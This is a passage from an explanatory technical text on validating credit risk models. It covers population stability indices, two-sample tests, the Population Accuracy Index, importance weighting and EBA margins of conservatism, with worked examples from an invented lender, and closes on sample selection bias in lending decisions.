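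Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend an expected count of at least five cases in every bin, or ten if the distribution is heavily skewed, and note that credit analysts typically use 10 to 20 bins. They prefer bins that follow the bank's rating grades or hold equal numbers of cases. Bins of equal width work poorly for PDs because most borrowers have low PDs and would fall into the first few bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu also suggest repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins, which would show whether the result depends on the number used.

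The ECB gives banks less freedom to choose bins. A bank whose LGD model has 20 grades or fewer uses the grades from its own validation. Any other bank must use 12 fixed segments of estimated LGD: 0% to 5%, 5% to 10%, nine ten-point segments from 10% to 100%, and one for estimates of 100% or more. Fixed segments stop a bank from choosing the bins that give the lowest PSI, but some segments may contain very few loans or none.

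The PSI cannot be calculated when a band is empty, because the formula would have to divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero. Suppose the lender's riskiest band disappears from the target population and the other four hold 25% each. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula skips any band with no current cases, which gives a PSI of 0.045. The usual rule reads this as "little change", although the missing band held a fifth of the old population. Another common fix is to replace the zero with a small number. With 0.1% in the empty band the PSI is about 1.10, and with 0.01% it is about 1.56. A validator who sees only the final PSI cannot tell how much of it comes from the fix.

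The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, which is zero only where both distributions are zero. It cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and in the example it is 0.075. When two samples come from the same population, it is about one-eighth of the PSI, so the PSI's cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 do not apply to it. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations with 200 cases in each sample, it gave fewer false alarms than the PSI but detected real changes 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the PSI.

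An empty bin can also be important, since it may reveal a gap like the lender's lack of old loans above £10,000. Bins based on the development sample can conceal such a gap. If the top bin is "£8,000 and over", a £25,000 loan is counted there like any other. A validator checking the EBA's requirement on ranges should therefore compare the smallest and largest values directly.

### Testing one input at a time

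The characteristic stability index (CSI) applies the PSI formula to a single input, such as occupation or income, instead of the score. Kruger and colleagues describe the PSI as a measure of the whole population and the CSI as a way to find which inputs have changed.

The distribution of scores can stay the same while the distributions of the inputs change. Suppose a scorecard gives 20 points for having a salary and 20 for owning a home, and the two are unrelated. In the development sample, 60% of borrowers are salaried and 40% own a home. In the target population, 40% are salaried and 60% own a home. In both, 24% of borrowers score 0, 52% score 20 and 24% score 40, so the PSI of the score is zero, but the CSI of each input is 0.16. The validator can see how the changes offset each other by multiplying each change in share by the points for that input. The drop in salaried borrowers lowers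 the average score by four points, and the rise in homeowners raises it by four.

The CSI shares the PSI's faults, including the arbitrary cut-offs. Testing many inputs also makes false alarms more likely. If a scorecard has ten unrelated inputs and none has changed, tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will flag at least one of them 40% of the time.

For a continuous input such as income, a validator can avoid bins by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. At each income, the test compares the share of each sample that earns that much or less. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the lender's five score bands, for example, the two riskiest bands hold 40% of the development sample and 25% of the target population. No other gap is larger, so the statistic is 0.15. For two continuous samples of n and m cases, the 95% limit is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), which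 is 0.19 with 100 cases in each sample and 0.061 with 1,000.

The KS test is weak at the ends of a distribution, where both cumulative shares are close to 0% or 100%. If the share of borrowers with loans above £9,000 rose from 1% to 3% and nothing else changed, the statistic would be only 0.02, too small for the test to detect with 1,000 cases in each sample. The standard limit also does not apply to binned scores because, as Potgieter and colleagues note, the correct limit then depends on the shares in the reference distribution.

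The KS test does not suit inputs with no natural order, such as occupation. The chi-square test compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected if the two samples had the same distribution. It squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. For the lender's five bands, the result is 6.6 with 100 cases in each sample and 66 with 1,000, against a limit of 9.49. Dividing the PSI of 0.135 by 1/n + 1/m gives 6.8 and 68. Kruger and colleagues call the two measures essentially the same once the PSI is scaled this way, so a validation report that includes both does not contain two independent pieces of evidence.

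The chi-square test would detect the rise in loans above £9,000 if the validator gave them their own category. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the test statistic is 10.2, which is above the limit of 3.84 for two categories. But like the PSI, the test ignores the order of the categories and becomes unreliable when the expected counts are very small.

Analysts often combine these tools. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which follows changes in lending data from year to year, uses the PSI and the KS test for numerical inputs, and the chi-square test and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for categorical ones.

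### When a trivial difference is significant

All these tests check for any difference, however small, so with enough data they almost always detect one. For the invented lender's 10,000 old loans and 12,000 current ones, the 95% limit for the PSI with five bins is only 0.0017. If 1.5% of borrowers moved from band 3 to band 4, the PSI would be about 0.0023, which is above the limit and therefore statistically significant. With the PDs given earlier, the move would reduce expected defaults by about two across the 12,000 current loans.

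Potgieter and colleagues found the same in their six examples with 10,000 borrowers in 20 grades. The KS test gave a p-value below 0.001 every time, even when the PSI was 0.0025. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed.) In every example, the number of borrowers rises steadily from the first grade to the last. This order produces the largest KS statistic, so the test might react less strongly to a more irregular change.

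One proposed test, the population resemblance statistic, has a built-in tolerance. The bank first decides how far the share of the population in any band may move, for instance by five percentage points. The test then checks whether the change is larger than that. A second, wider tolerance separates models that need closer monitoring from models that need rebuilding.

This is a better question, but the recommended formula for setting the tolerance largely undoes the improvement. It ties the tolerance to the standard error of a band's share, which shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal grades, the chosen settings allow a change of only 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 borrowers in a grade of 500. One of the six examples failed outright with a PSI of 0.0045. A tolerance based on the effect on the bank's losses would not shrink just because the sample grew.

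### Changes that single-input tests miss

Two samples can match on each input separately and still contain different kinds of borrower. For example, a lender might record whether applicants already have another loan and whether their income is below £30,000.

| | Development sample | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| Another loan, low income | 25% | 50% |
| Another loan, higher income | 25% | 0% |
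| No other loan, low income | 25% | 0% |
| No other loan, higher income | 25% | 50% |

In both the development sample and the target population, half the people have another loan and half have a low income, so the CSI, KS and chi-square statistics are zero for each input. But the two inputs are independent in the development sample, while in the target population the people with another loan are exactly the people with low incomes. If borrowers with both features default at 10% and everyone else at 2%, the overall default rate is 4% in the development sample and 6% in the target population.

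The PSI of the score might detect this, because a score combines inputs. If each feature changed the score by 20 points, the middle score would disappear from the target population. But if the scorecard gave no points for one of the features, the score would have the same distribution in both groups.

Validators can also compare correlations, which takes little extra effort. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026), a paper about systems built from several language models, pairs the PSI with a measure of how much the correlations between numerical variables have changed. In the lender's example, the correlation rises from 0 to 1. But a correlation describes only a straight-line relationship between two inputs. Suppose two yes/no inputs are independent and evenly split, and a third is "yes" exactly when the first two differ. Every pair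 then has a correlation of zero, just as if all three inputs were unrelated.

Testing every combination of input values directly soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A scorecard with ten inputs has only 45 pairs of inputs to test, but the values of all ten can combine in far more ways than any sample could cover.

### Training a model to tell the samples apart

A classifier two-sample test lets a machine-learning model search for these combinations. If the model can learn to tell which sample a record came from, the samples must differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out a procedure that the lender could follow:

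1. Take equal numbers of records from the two groups, say 10,000 from each, and label them "development" and "target".
2. Shuffle the 20,000 records and divide them at random into a training half and a test half.
3. Train a classifier on the first half to predict the label from the inputs.
4. Measure the share of labels it predicts correctly in the second half.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

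If the two groups have the same distribution, any classifier's accuracy at telling them apart averages 50%, with a standard error of √(1 / (4 × number of test records)). With 10,000 test records, the standard error is half a percentage point, so accuracy would exceed about 50.8% by chance only 5% of the time. With 200 test records, the 5% threshold is about 55.8%.

In the example of loans and incomes, a classifier does best by answering "target" when someone has both features or neither, and "development" otherwise. This rule is right for everyone in the target population and half of the development sample, an accuracy of 75%. A standard logistic regression that only adds up the effects of the two inputs would learn almost nothing, because each input has the same average in both groups. A decision tree that splits on one input and then on the other could find the rule. An accuracy near 50%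 may therefore mean either that the samples are alike or that the classifier was too simple to tell them apart.

Doubling the accuracy of the best possible classifier and subtracting 100% gives the share of cases that would have to change for one distribution to match the other. An accuracy of 75%, for example, means that half would have to change. The best accuracy for the lender's five score bands is 57.5%, only 7.5 points above guessing, which means that 15% of borrowers would have to move to another band. A real classifier is usually less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy tends to understate the difference.

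Equal group sizes matter because if the lender used all 10,000 old loans and all 12,000 current ones, a classifier that labeled every loan "target" would be right 54.5% of the time without having learned any difference between the groups.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest checking which records the classifier labels most confidently and which inputs it relies on. If the classifier confidently labels some of the lender's current borrowers "target", those borrowers probably have few counterparts in the development sample. These checks can also reveal a spurious result. A loan's start date or a change in how staff record occupations would show which sample almost every record came from, so the validator should remove the inputs responsible and repeat the test. High accuracy may also come from inputs that have little to do with default, which is one reason to use tests based on the credit model's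 performance.

In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared academic papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial with 216 test papers, and wrongly reported a difference in only 0.2% of trials when both groups were Bayesian. The network's advantage is smaller for a single input. When they compared two distributions with the same mean and variance but different shapes, the Kuiper test, which is related to the KS test, did best, and the neural network was close behind.

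### Other tests for many inputs

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the classifier test is unsuitable for small data sets, because records used to train the classifier cannot also be used to measure its accuracy. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it counts predictions made with 51% and 99% confidence the same. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead, which brings the test close to a likelihood ratio test, the standard way to compare how well two hypotheses explain the same data.

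Theory gives some support to the simpler version. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas and Wasserman (2016) studied two normal distributions that differ only in their means. They found that the accuracy of a simple linear classifier detects the difference at the best achievable rate as samples grow, though it may need more data than the best test by a fixed factor. The result does not extend to changes like the lender's, where the averages stay the same.

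In a kernel test, the analyst chooses a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two records are, and compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between records from different samples. If the distributions are the same, these averages should be about equal. A kernel dominated by income might miss a change in occupations, so *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) trains a neural network to find a useful kernel. The paper also proves that a classifier test is equivalent to a kernel test with a particular kernel.

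Recent work deals with data with more variables than records. *Maximum-of-Differences Test for Comparing Multivariate K-Sample Distributions* (2026) introduces a test that can compare several samples at once, which would suit a lender comparing applicants from six different years. Its simulations use 150 or 300 records with 50 to 500 variables and change the averages, the relationships between variables or the shape of the distribution. The new test and its competitors all kept false alarms close to the intended rate. However, the simulated variables follow smooth, bell-shaped distributions, unlike bank records, which mix amounts, categories and missing answers.

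A validator may also want to know whether two samples still differ after accounting for a known difference. If the lender now has more self-employed borrowers, for example, loan sizes may have changed only because self-employed people borrow larger amounts. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, a 2024 paper, adapts the classifier test for this by weighting the records in one sample so that the inputs known to differ match those in the other. If the classifier still does better than chance, something else has changed. The method depends on accurate weights, so the paper uses a larger share of the data to estimate them, leaving fewer records for the test itself.

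## How validators judge whether a difference matters and correct for it

No development sample matches its target population exactly, so the validator has to decide whether the difference makes the model's predictions worse and, if so, what the bank should do about it.

### An index of lost precision

A model's predictions are most precise for the kinds of borrower that are common in its development sample. Taplin and Hunt (2019), in *The Population Accuracy Index*, built a measure on this fact, which they call the Prediction Accuracy Index (PAI) in the paper itself:

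PAI = average variance of predictions for the target population ÷ average variance of predictions for the development sample

The variance measures how much a predicted average outcome would change if the analysts drew a new development sample and refit the model. The calculation requires borrowers' inputs but not their outcomes, so a validator can do it on the day the model goes live.

For a linear model with one input, the variance of the prediction at the value x is proportional to

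1/n + (x − m)² / (n × s²)

where n is the size of the development sample, m is the input's mean and s its standard deviation. Across the development sample, (x − m)² averages s², so the whole expression averages 2/n. Across a target population with mean m_t and standard deviation s_t, (x − m)² averages s_t² + (m_t − m)². Dividing one average by the other gives

PAI = ½ × [1 + (s_t² + (m_t − m)²) / s²]

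Suppose the invented lender's old loans averaged £5,000 with a standard deviation of £2,000. If current loans average £7,000 with the same standard deviation, the PAI is 1.5. If current loans still average £5,000 but their standard deviation has fallen to £1,000, the PAI is about 0.63, because fewer loans lie at the extremes, where predictions are least precise.

Taplin and Hunt treat PAI values below 1.1 as no significant deterioration, values from 1.1 to 1.5 as a reason to investigate, and higher values as a significant loss of accuracy. They compare the PAI with the PSI on two hypothetical populations, using ten bands that each hold 10% of the development sample. One population has 21% of its cases in each of the two outermost bands, and the other has 3%. The PSI is 0.25 for both, but the PAI is 1.78 for the first and 0.73 for the second. The second pattern is common after a bank introduces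 a better scorecard and stops accepting the most extreme applicants, so a bank that relied on the PSI might rebuild a model that still worked.

The index can also be calculated for several inputs together. In another of Taplin and Hunt's examples, the index for each of two correlated inputs is close to 1 (0.93 and 1.02), but their joint index is 5.43 because many target cases combine a high value of one input with a low value of the other, and no development case does.

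Like the PSI's cut-offs, the PAI's have the weakness that they don't depend on how large the errors are. A PAI of 1.5 means that the standard error of a typical prediction has risen by 22%. That hardly matters if the standard error of a PD has risen from 0.1 percentage points to 0.12, but it might matter if the rise is from 2 points to 2.4.

More seriously, the index measures only variance and assumes that the model has the right form. In the earlier example of borrowers with other loans and low incomes, people with both features defaulted at 10% and everyone else at 2%. A linear model that adds the effects of the two features would predict 8% for people with both, 4% for people with one and 0% for people with neither. Half of the target population has both features and half has neither, so the model would predict an average default rate of 4% when the true rate is 6%, yet the PAI is exactly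 1.00. The index also cannot detect concept shift, because it does not use outcomes.

### Testing outside data on the bank's own cases

Kruger and colleagues measure prediction error directly. Their test is for a bank that wants to add other lenders' records to its own, and it has five steps:

1. Split the bank's own cases at random into a build set and a test set.
2. Fit a model to the build set.
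3. Add the outside data to the build set and fit the same type of model to the combined data.
4. Use both models to predict the outcomes in the test set, and compare their mean squared errors. The outside data pass if the second model has the lower error.
5. If it does not, compare the two models' errors case by case and test whether the difference is statistically significant. The outside data also pass if it is not.

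Kruger and colleagues tried this on LGD for large companies and smaller businesses, using records from Global Credit Data, a non-profit association that pools banks' loss data. They used defaults from 2000 to 2015 and a linear model with up to six inputs: the amount owed, the type of loan, its place in the order of repayment, the borrower's industry, and whether the loan had a guarantee or collateral.

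The database does not show which bank supplied each record, so for their first study they invented a bank by drawing a random quarter of the South African cases. Of the 3,831 cases, the bank received 958, with 767 in the build set and 191 in the test set. Adding the other 2,873 South African cases to the build set reduced the error on the test set, so those cases passed. They acknowledge that this was to be expected. The added cases came from the same distribution as the bank's own, and a procedure that accepted any data would also have accepted them. The study shows how to carry out the test, but not that the test can reject unsuitable data.

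Kruger and colleagues also calculated the PAI alongside their own test. They regard values between 0.9 and 1.1 as typical of the bank's data, and values below 0.5 or above 1.5 as atypical. For the model built on the bank's data alone, the PAI comparing the test set with the build set was 0.86, which under their rule calls for further investigation. This was a false alarm, because they had split the bank's cases at random, and they concede that the 0.9 to 1.1 band may be too strict. The model built on the combined data had a PAI of 1.09, just inside the band. Taplin and Hunt's original cut-offs would not have flagged either result, because they have no lower limit. Kruger and colleagues added one to catch outside data that differ from the bank's in either direction, which is hard to square with their argument that some difference enriches a model.

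The second study used all the South African cases as the bank's own data, with 3,065 in the build set and 766 in the test set, and added the records of 42 other countries one country at a time. The table shows the countries with the lowest and highest errors on the South African test set. The study gives only letters for these countries, not names.

| | South Africa alone | With Country L (lowest error) | With Country AH (highest error) |
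|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cases added | 0 | 272 | 18,580 |
| Foreign share of the data used to fit the model | 0% | 8% | 86% |
| Share of the variation in losses that the model explains in those data | 32.5% | 28.3% | 7.4% |

The model built on South African data alone had a mean squared error of 10.64%, and none of the 42 countries lowered it. Kruger and colleagues still judged 12 countries representative because their squared and absolute errors did not differ significantly from the South African model's and their PAI was between 0.9 and 1.1. Another three countries had a PAI in that range but failed both error tests, as one would expect if their loans had similar inputs to the South African ones but led to different losses.

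### What "not significantly worse" can show

A pass at step 5 means the test set contained too little evidence of harm, either because the outside data are suitable or because there were too few of them to do much damage. Country L contributed only 8% of the combined data, so its losses could have followed a different pattern without changing the model much. Country AH contributed 86% and largely determined the fitted model. The ranking of countries therefore depends partly on how many records each one supplied. A bank could separate the effect of suitability from the effect of quantity by adding the same number of cases from every country.

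The test is also poor at detecting errors in the overall level of losses. Individual losses are very hard to predict, so the mean squared error is 10.64%, which means a typical error of about 33 percentage points in the LGD of a single loan. Suppose the original model is right on average, and adding foreign data lowers every predicted LGD by 3 points but changes nothing else. The mean squared error rises by 0.03², or 0.09 points, to 10.73%. With 766 test cases, the difference would typically be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. The foreign data would probably pass the test, even though a bank with a true average LGD of 40% would then underestimate its expected losses by 7.5%.

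Comparing the average predicted LGD with the average actual LGD would be twice as sensitive, putting the 3-point gap about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Kruger and colleagues recognise that a bank must look at the level of losses separately if it wants to use outside data for calibration. They note that even Country L, the best performer, had an average LGD more than 10% below South Africa's.

A stricter procedure would reverse the burden of proof. The bank would decide in advance how much extra error it could accept and admit outside data only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lay below that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 points, the observed increase is 0.2 points and the confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5 or slightly above. The data would pass step 5, because the interval includes zero, but fail the stricter test. Medical researchers use this approach, called a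 non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

Even a convincing pass would apply only to cases like those in the test set. If the lender's own records contain no loans above £10,000, for example, the test cannot show whether outside data improve predictions for larger loans, which may be the main reason the lender wants the data. A new lender with no records cannot run the test at all. In *Using model performance to assess representativeness of data for model development*, a dissertation based on the article, Kruger (2023) leaves that problem to future research and adds that the authors tried the method only with a linear model and squared error.

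### Weighting the sample to match the population

If a difference matters, the bank may be able to correct for it without collecting new data. Suppose the bank has a sample of 1,000 borrowers, 900 salaried and 100 self-employed, but its target population is half salaried and half self-employed. Salaried borrowers default at 2% and self-employed borrowers at 8%. The sample therefore contains 18 + 8 = 26 defaults, a rate of 2.6%, while the expected rate in the target population is 5.0%.

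The correction assumes covariate shift, so P(y | x) must be the same in both groups. Let L(x, y) be any quantity the bank wants to average over the target population, such as the model's squared error or simply y itself. Its average there is

Σ P_target(x) × P(y | x) × L(x, y)

summed over all combinations of x and y. Multiplying and dividing by P_dev(x) changes nothing, and gives

Σ P_dev(x) × P(y | x) × [P_target(x) / P_dev(x)] × L(x, y)

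This is an average over the development sample, with each case weighted by the bracketed ratio, called its importance weight. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the method to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

| | Salaried | Self-employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the sample | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Importance weight | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | |
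| Weighted borrowers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Defaults in the sample | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Weighted defaults | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The weighted default rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5.0%, as it should be.

With many inputs, the bank has to estimate the weights, and it can do this by reusing the classifier that tells development records from target records. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, a borrower's weight is the estimated probability of "target" divided by the estimated probability of "development". A self-employed borrower has a 5/6 probability of coming from the target group, so the weight is (5/6) / (1/6) = 5. A classifier can be accurate enough to show that the two groups differ but still estimate these probabilities too poorly to produce good weights.

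Weighting does not always change the model. A scorecard that gives salaried and self-employed borrowers separate PDs will estimate 2% and 8% with or without weights. The weights matter for averages across the portfolio and for models that are too simple to fit every group well. For instance, a model that gives every borrower the same PD would estimate 2.6% without weights and 5.0% with them.

### The effective sample size

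The weighted estimate has the right average but is less reliable, because 100 borrowers now account for half the total weight. One more default among them would raise the estimated rate from 5.0% to 5.5%. Statisticians summarise the loss of information as an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The weighted sample is about as informative as 360 borrowers drawn directly from the target population. This figure is approximate because it is calculated from the weights alone, without the outcomes. It is somewhat too high here because the outcomes of the heavily weighted borrowers vary more. The standard error of the 5.0% estimate is about 1.4 percentage points, which is what a direct sample of about 250 borrowers would give.

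Discarding 800 salaried borrowers at random would also restore the 50/50 mix, but it would leave only 200 records and raise the standard error to about 1.5 points. Kruger and colleagues repeat older advice to remove records from over-represented regions or industries in this way. Discarding records is simpler than weighting them but loses some information.

The effective sample size falls quickly when several inputs differ. If a second, unrelated input differed between the groups as much as occupation does, it would be about 130, and with a third, about 47. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that variance may increase sharply as the number of inputs grows. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends selecting inputs before weighting, and supports this with experiments on real data. The lender could safely leave out an input that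 has nothing to do with default, such as the day of the week people applied. If it left out one that does affect default, the estimate would stay biased.

The lender could also cap the weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. A cap of 3 would raise the effective sample size from 360 to about 540, but the estimated default rate would fall to 4.25%, below the true rate of 5.0%. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies such limits mathematically by showing that the average squared weight controls both the variance of the weighted error and the effective sample size.

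For a continuous input such as income, the weights may have no upper limit. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that a few cases, or even one, can then dominate the result, and that the usual guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, which it often is not. For two normal distributions with the same mean, that average becomes infinite once the target population's variance reaches twice the development sample's, at which point the PAI for that input would be 1.5. The calculated effective sample size can still look large in such a case if the sample contains none of the rare borrowers with very large weights.

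### When no weight will work

Weighting requires overlap, the condition that every kind of case in the target population also occurs in the development sample. If all 1,000 sampled borrowers were salaried, the weight for self-employed borrowers would be 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. A careless analyst might not notice, because every borrower in the sample would have a weight of 0.5, the weighted default rate would be 2%, and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. But the average weight should be about 1, and an average of 0.5 shows that half of the target population has no counterpart in the sample.

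The lender would then have to find records of self-employed borrowers elsewhere, stop using the model for them, or assume something about their risk. It has the same choices for its loans above £10,000. A model can still produce a PD for a £25,000 loan by extending the pattern found in smaller loans, but no record in the sample can show whether the pattern continues.

Weighting also fails under concept shift. Suppose a slump in building work raises the default rate of self-employed borrowers from 8% to 12%. The true rate in the target population becomes 7.0%, but the weighted estimate remains 5.0%, because the weights adjust the share of self-employed borrowers in the sample, not their default rate. The same happens if more of the self-employed are now new starters and the application form does not record this. An analyst who weights accepted applicants to represent rejected ones faces both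 problems.

### The EBA's two remedies

The EBA lets the bank rank borrowers using a different sample that is closer to its application portfolio, such as recent loans only, but this sample is smaller. By the measure above, the lender would need about 360 recent loans in the right mix to match the information in its 1,000 weighted loans.

For calibration, the bank keeps all its data. If the data give a biased estimate, the bank makes what the EBA calls an appropriate adjustment, which can raise or lower the estimate and should make it as accurate as possible. The bank must provide evidence that the adjustment achieves this. That evidence matters because a downward adjustment also reduces the capital the bank has to hold. The bank may leave data out when working out the size of the adjustment, but not when calculating the observed average to be adjusted.

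The bank then adds a margin of conservatism to cover the remaining uncertainty. The margin has three parts:

- **Category A** covers faults in data and methods, such as missing default dates, outdated information about borrowers or outside data that represent the bank's own portfolio poorly.
- **Category B** covers changes in lending standards, recovery policies, the market or the law, as well as expected changes in the portfolio that past data do not yet reflect.
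- **Category C** covers general estimation error, the uncertainty that comes from estimating anything from a limited number of cases.

The margins for A and B can be zero, but the margin for C must always be positive. The bank adds the three together. The EBA accepts that they are not independent, since an adjustment under A or B can affect the estimation error in C, but it preferred a simple sum to a more complex formula that banks might apply differently.

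In the EBA's example, the size of arrears that counts towards default changes. A bank that stored its balances monthly instead of daily cannot reconstruct exactly which old loans would have defaulted under the new rule. It can run both rules side by side for a while, calculate how much the number of defaults changes, and apply that correction to earlier years. The bank could then base the margin on the 90% confidence interval around the corrected default rates, though the EBA leaves the method to the bank.

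The invented lender could do something similar if it set a single PD for all its borrowers. (If it calibrated salaried and self-employed borrowers separately, the change in mix would not bias either PD.) Its historical default rate is 2.6%, and adjusting for the new mix adds 2.4 percentage points. Suppose it bases its margins on a one-sided 90% limit, which is 1.28 standard errors above the estimate.

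| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Historical default rate | 2.60 |
| Adjustment for the change in mix | +2.40 |
| Best estimate | 5.00 |
| Category A: occupation missing from some old records (assumed) | +0.20 |
| Category B: extra uncertainty caused by the adjustment | +1.12 |
| Category C: estimation error before the adjustment | +0.64 |
| PD used for capital | 6.96 |

The lender may use the best estimate of 5.0% to set interest rates, because the EBA allows banks to leave the margin out for internal purposes, but it must use 6.96% to calculate capital. More than half of the margin comes from having only 100 self-employed borrowers in the sample, so the lender has a financial reason to collect better data. Even after making an adjustment, the EBA requires the bank to deal with the underlying fault and keep checking that the adjustment is adequate.

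A margin only raises the level of the estimates. Adding about two points to every PD would not correct a scorecard that ranked the self-employed wrongly. If the sample contained no self-employed borrowers, the lender would have no data to calculate the adjustment or its uncertainty. The EBA therefore asks banks to consider whether the deficiencies and the resulting margin are large enough to cast doubt on the model's soundness.

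## How a bank's own decisions bias its credit and fraud data

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 20,000 people apply to a lender in a year and it accepts 8,000. Its next scorecard will have to judge everyone who applies, called the through-the-door population, but only the 8,000 will have repayment records. The lender chose them because it expected them to repay, so they probably default less often than the other 12,000 would have. Applying their default rate to all applicants would therefore probably understate the risk. This error is called sample selection bias, and it arises when the process that determines which outcomes the lender sees is related to the outcomes themselves. Kiefer and Larson (2004) examined this bias in a working paper for the OCC.

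Machine-learning researchers call outcomes of this kind selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that arise only after acceptance. A blocked card payment was either genuine or fraudulent, even if nobody finds out which. A refused applicant never had a loan to default on, so their "true" default risk is the risk they would have carried on a particular loan, which might have been different with a larger loan or a higher interest rate.

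### Applicants and existing loans

This problem largely doesn't affect capital models, because their application portfolios contain no refused applicants. But it returns if the lender relaxes its rules. If the lender lowers its cut-off score in January, for example, its portfolio on 30 June will include borrowers it would have refused a year earlier, and the old development sample contains nobody like them.

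### Three kinds of missing outcome

Write a = 1 if the lender accepts an applicant and a = 0 if it refuses. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, apply a standard statistical classification of missing data to lending. Outcomes are missing completely at random if

P(a | x, y) = P(a)

which means that acceptance has nothing to do with the recorded inputs or with repayment. A lender that drew lots would meet this condition, and its borrowers would be a fair sample of its applicants.

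Outcomes are missing at random, a confusing name for a different condition, if

P(a | x, y) = P(a | x)

Here acceptance depends on the recorded inputs, but among applicants with the same inputs it is unrelated to who would default. A bank meets this condition if a computer makes every decision from a score and the bank keeps all the inputs to that score. The probability of default given the inputs, P(y | x), is then the same for accepted applicants as for all applicants, so the two groups differ only in the distribution of their inputs, which is called covariate shift.

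A strict cut-off leaves no overlap in score between accepted and rejected applicants, so the lender has no outcomes for scores below it. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, no accepted borrower had a value between −3 and 1 on one of the inputs, the range where applicants were most concentrated.

Outcomes are missing not at random if

P(a | x, y) ≠ P(a | x)

This happens when something unrecorded influences both acceptance and repayment. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject applicants with a County Court Judgment (a court order to pay a debt), even though the scorecard does not use that information and would accept them. An automated lender can have the same problem if a privacy rule or a change of data supplier removes an input that its previous scorecard used.

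Applicants' decisions can also bias the data. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that people probably use private information when they decide whether to accept a loan. If applicants with secure jobs find cheaper loans elsewhere, those who accept may be riskier than their application forms suggest. This would bias the lender's data in the opposite direction from careful underwriting, which favours applicants who are safer than their forms suggest.

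No test on the lender's records can show whether unrecorded information influenced its lending decisions. Such a test would need the outcomes of the applicants who did not get loans, according to *Reject Inference*, an article based on a doctoral thesis. A validator instead has to find out how often staff overrode the score, what reasons they gave and which inputs each earlier scorecard used.

### An underwriter who knows more than the scorecard

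Suppose 1,000 applicants fall in the same score band, and 200 of them would default if all 1,000 received loans. An underwriter calls the applicants' employers, accepts 400 of the applicants and keeps no record of the calls.

| | Applicants | Defaults if given a loan | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Refused | 600 | 160 | 26.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Analysts who fit a scorecard to the accepted loans will give this band a PD of 10%. That is correct for the people the underwriter would approve, so the lender may notice nothing wrong while she keeps deciding whom to approve. But if the lender replaces her with the scorecard and accepts the whole band, it will expect 100 defaults and get 200. With loans of £5,000 and an LGD of 40%, it will lose £400,000 instead of the £200,000 it expected.

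Comparing recorded inputs may not reveal this, because accepted and refused applicants may have given similar answers on their forms. Weighting does not help either, because if each accepted borrower counted 2.5 times to represent all 1,000 applicants, the 40 defaults would become 100 and the default rate would still be 10%.

The data would have been better if the calls had told the underwriter nothing useful, because her 400 borrowers would then have defaulted at about 20%, like the band as a whole. The lender could have avoided the problem by recording what each employer said, provided the underwriter accepted at least some applicants after every kind of answer.

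If the lender assumes nothing about the 600 refused applicants, anywhere from none to all of them could have defaulted, so the band's default rate could be between 4% and 64%. Rambachan and colleagues narrow such ranges by limiting how far the risk of refused applicants can differ from that of accepted applicants with the same inputs. If the lender is confident that the refused applicants' default rate is between 0 and 20 percentage points higher than the accepted applicants' rate, it can narrow the range for the band to between 10% and 22%.

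They applied this method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumption substantially changed which applicants the models classed as low risk. An analysis that ignored unrecorded information suggested that an existing credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong the influence of unrecorded information would have to be for this difference in accuracy to disappear.

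A validator can use the same approach. If the lender would lose money on the band at any default rate above 16%, the accepted applicants' 10% rate doesn't show that the band is safe. A default rate of only 20% among the refused applicants would bring the average up to 16%, and an underwriter wouldn't need unusual skill to create a gap of that size.

### Accuracy measured on accepted borrowers

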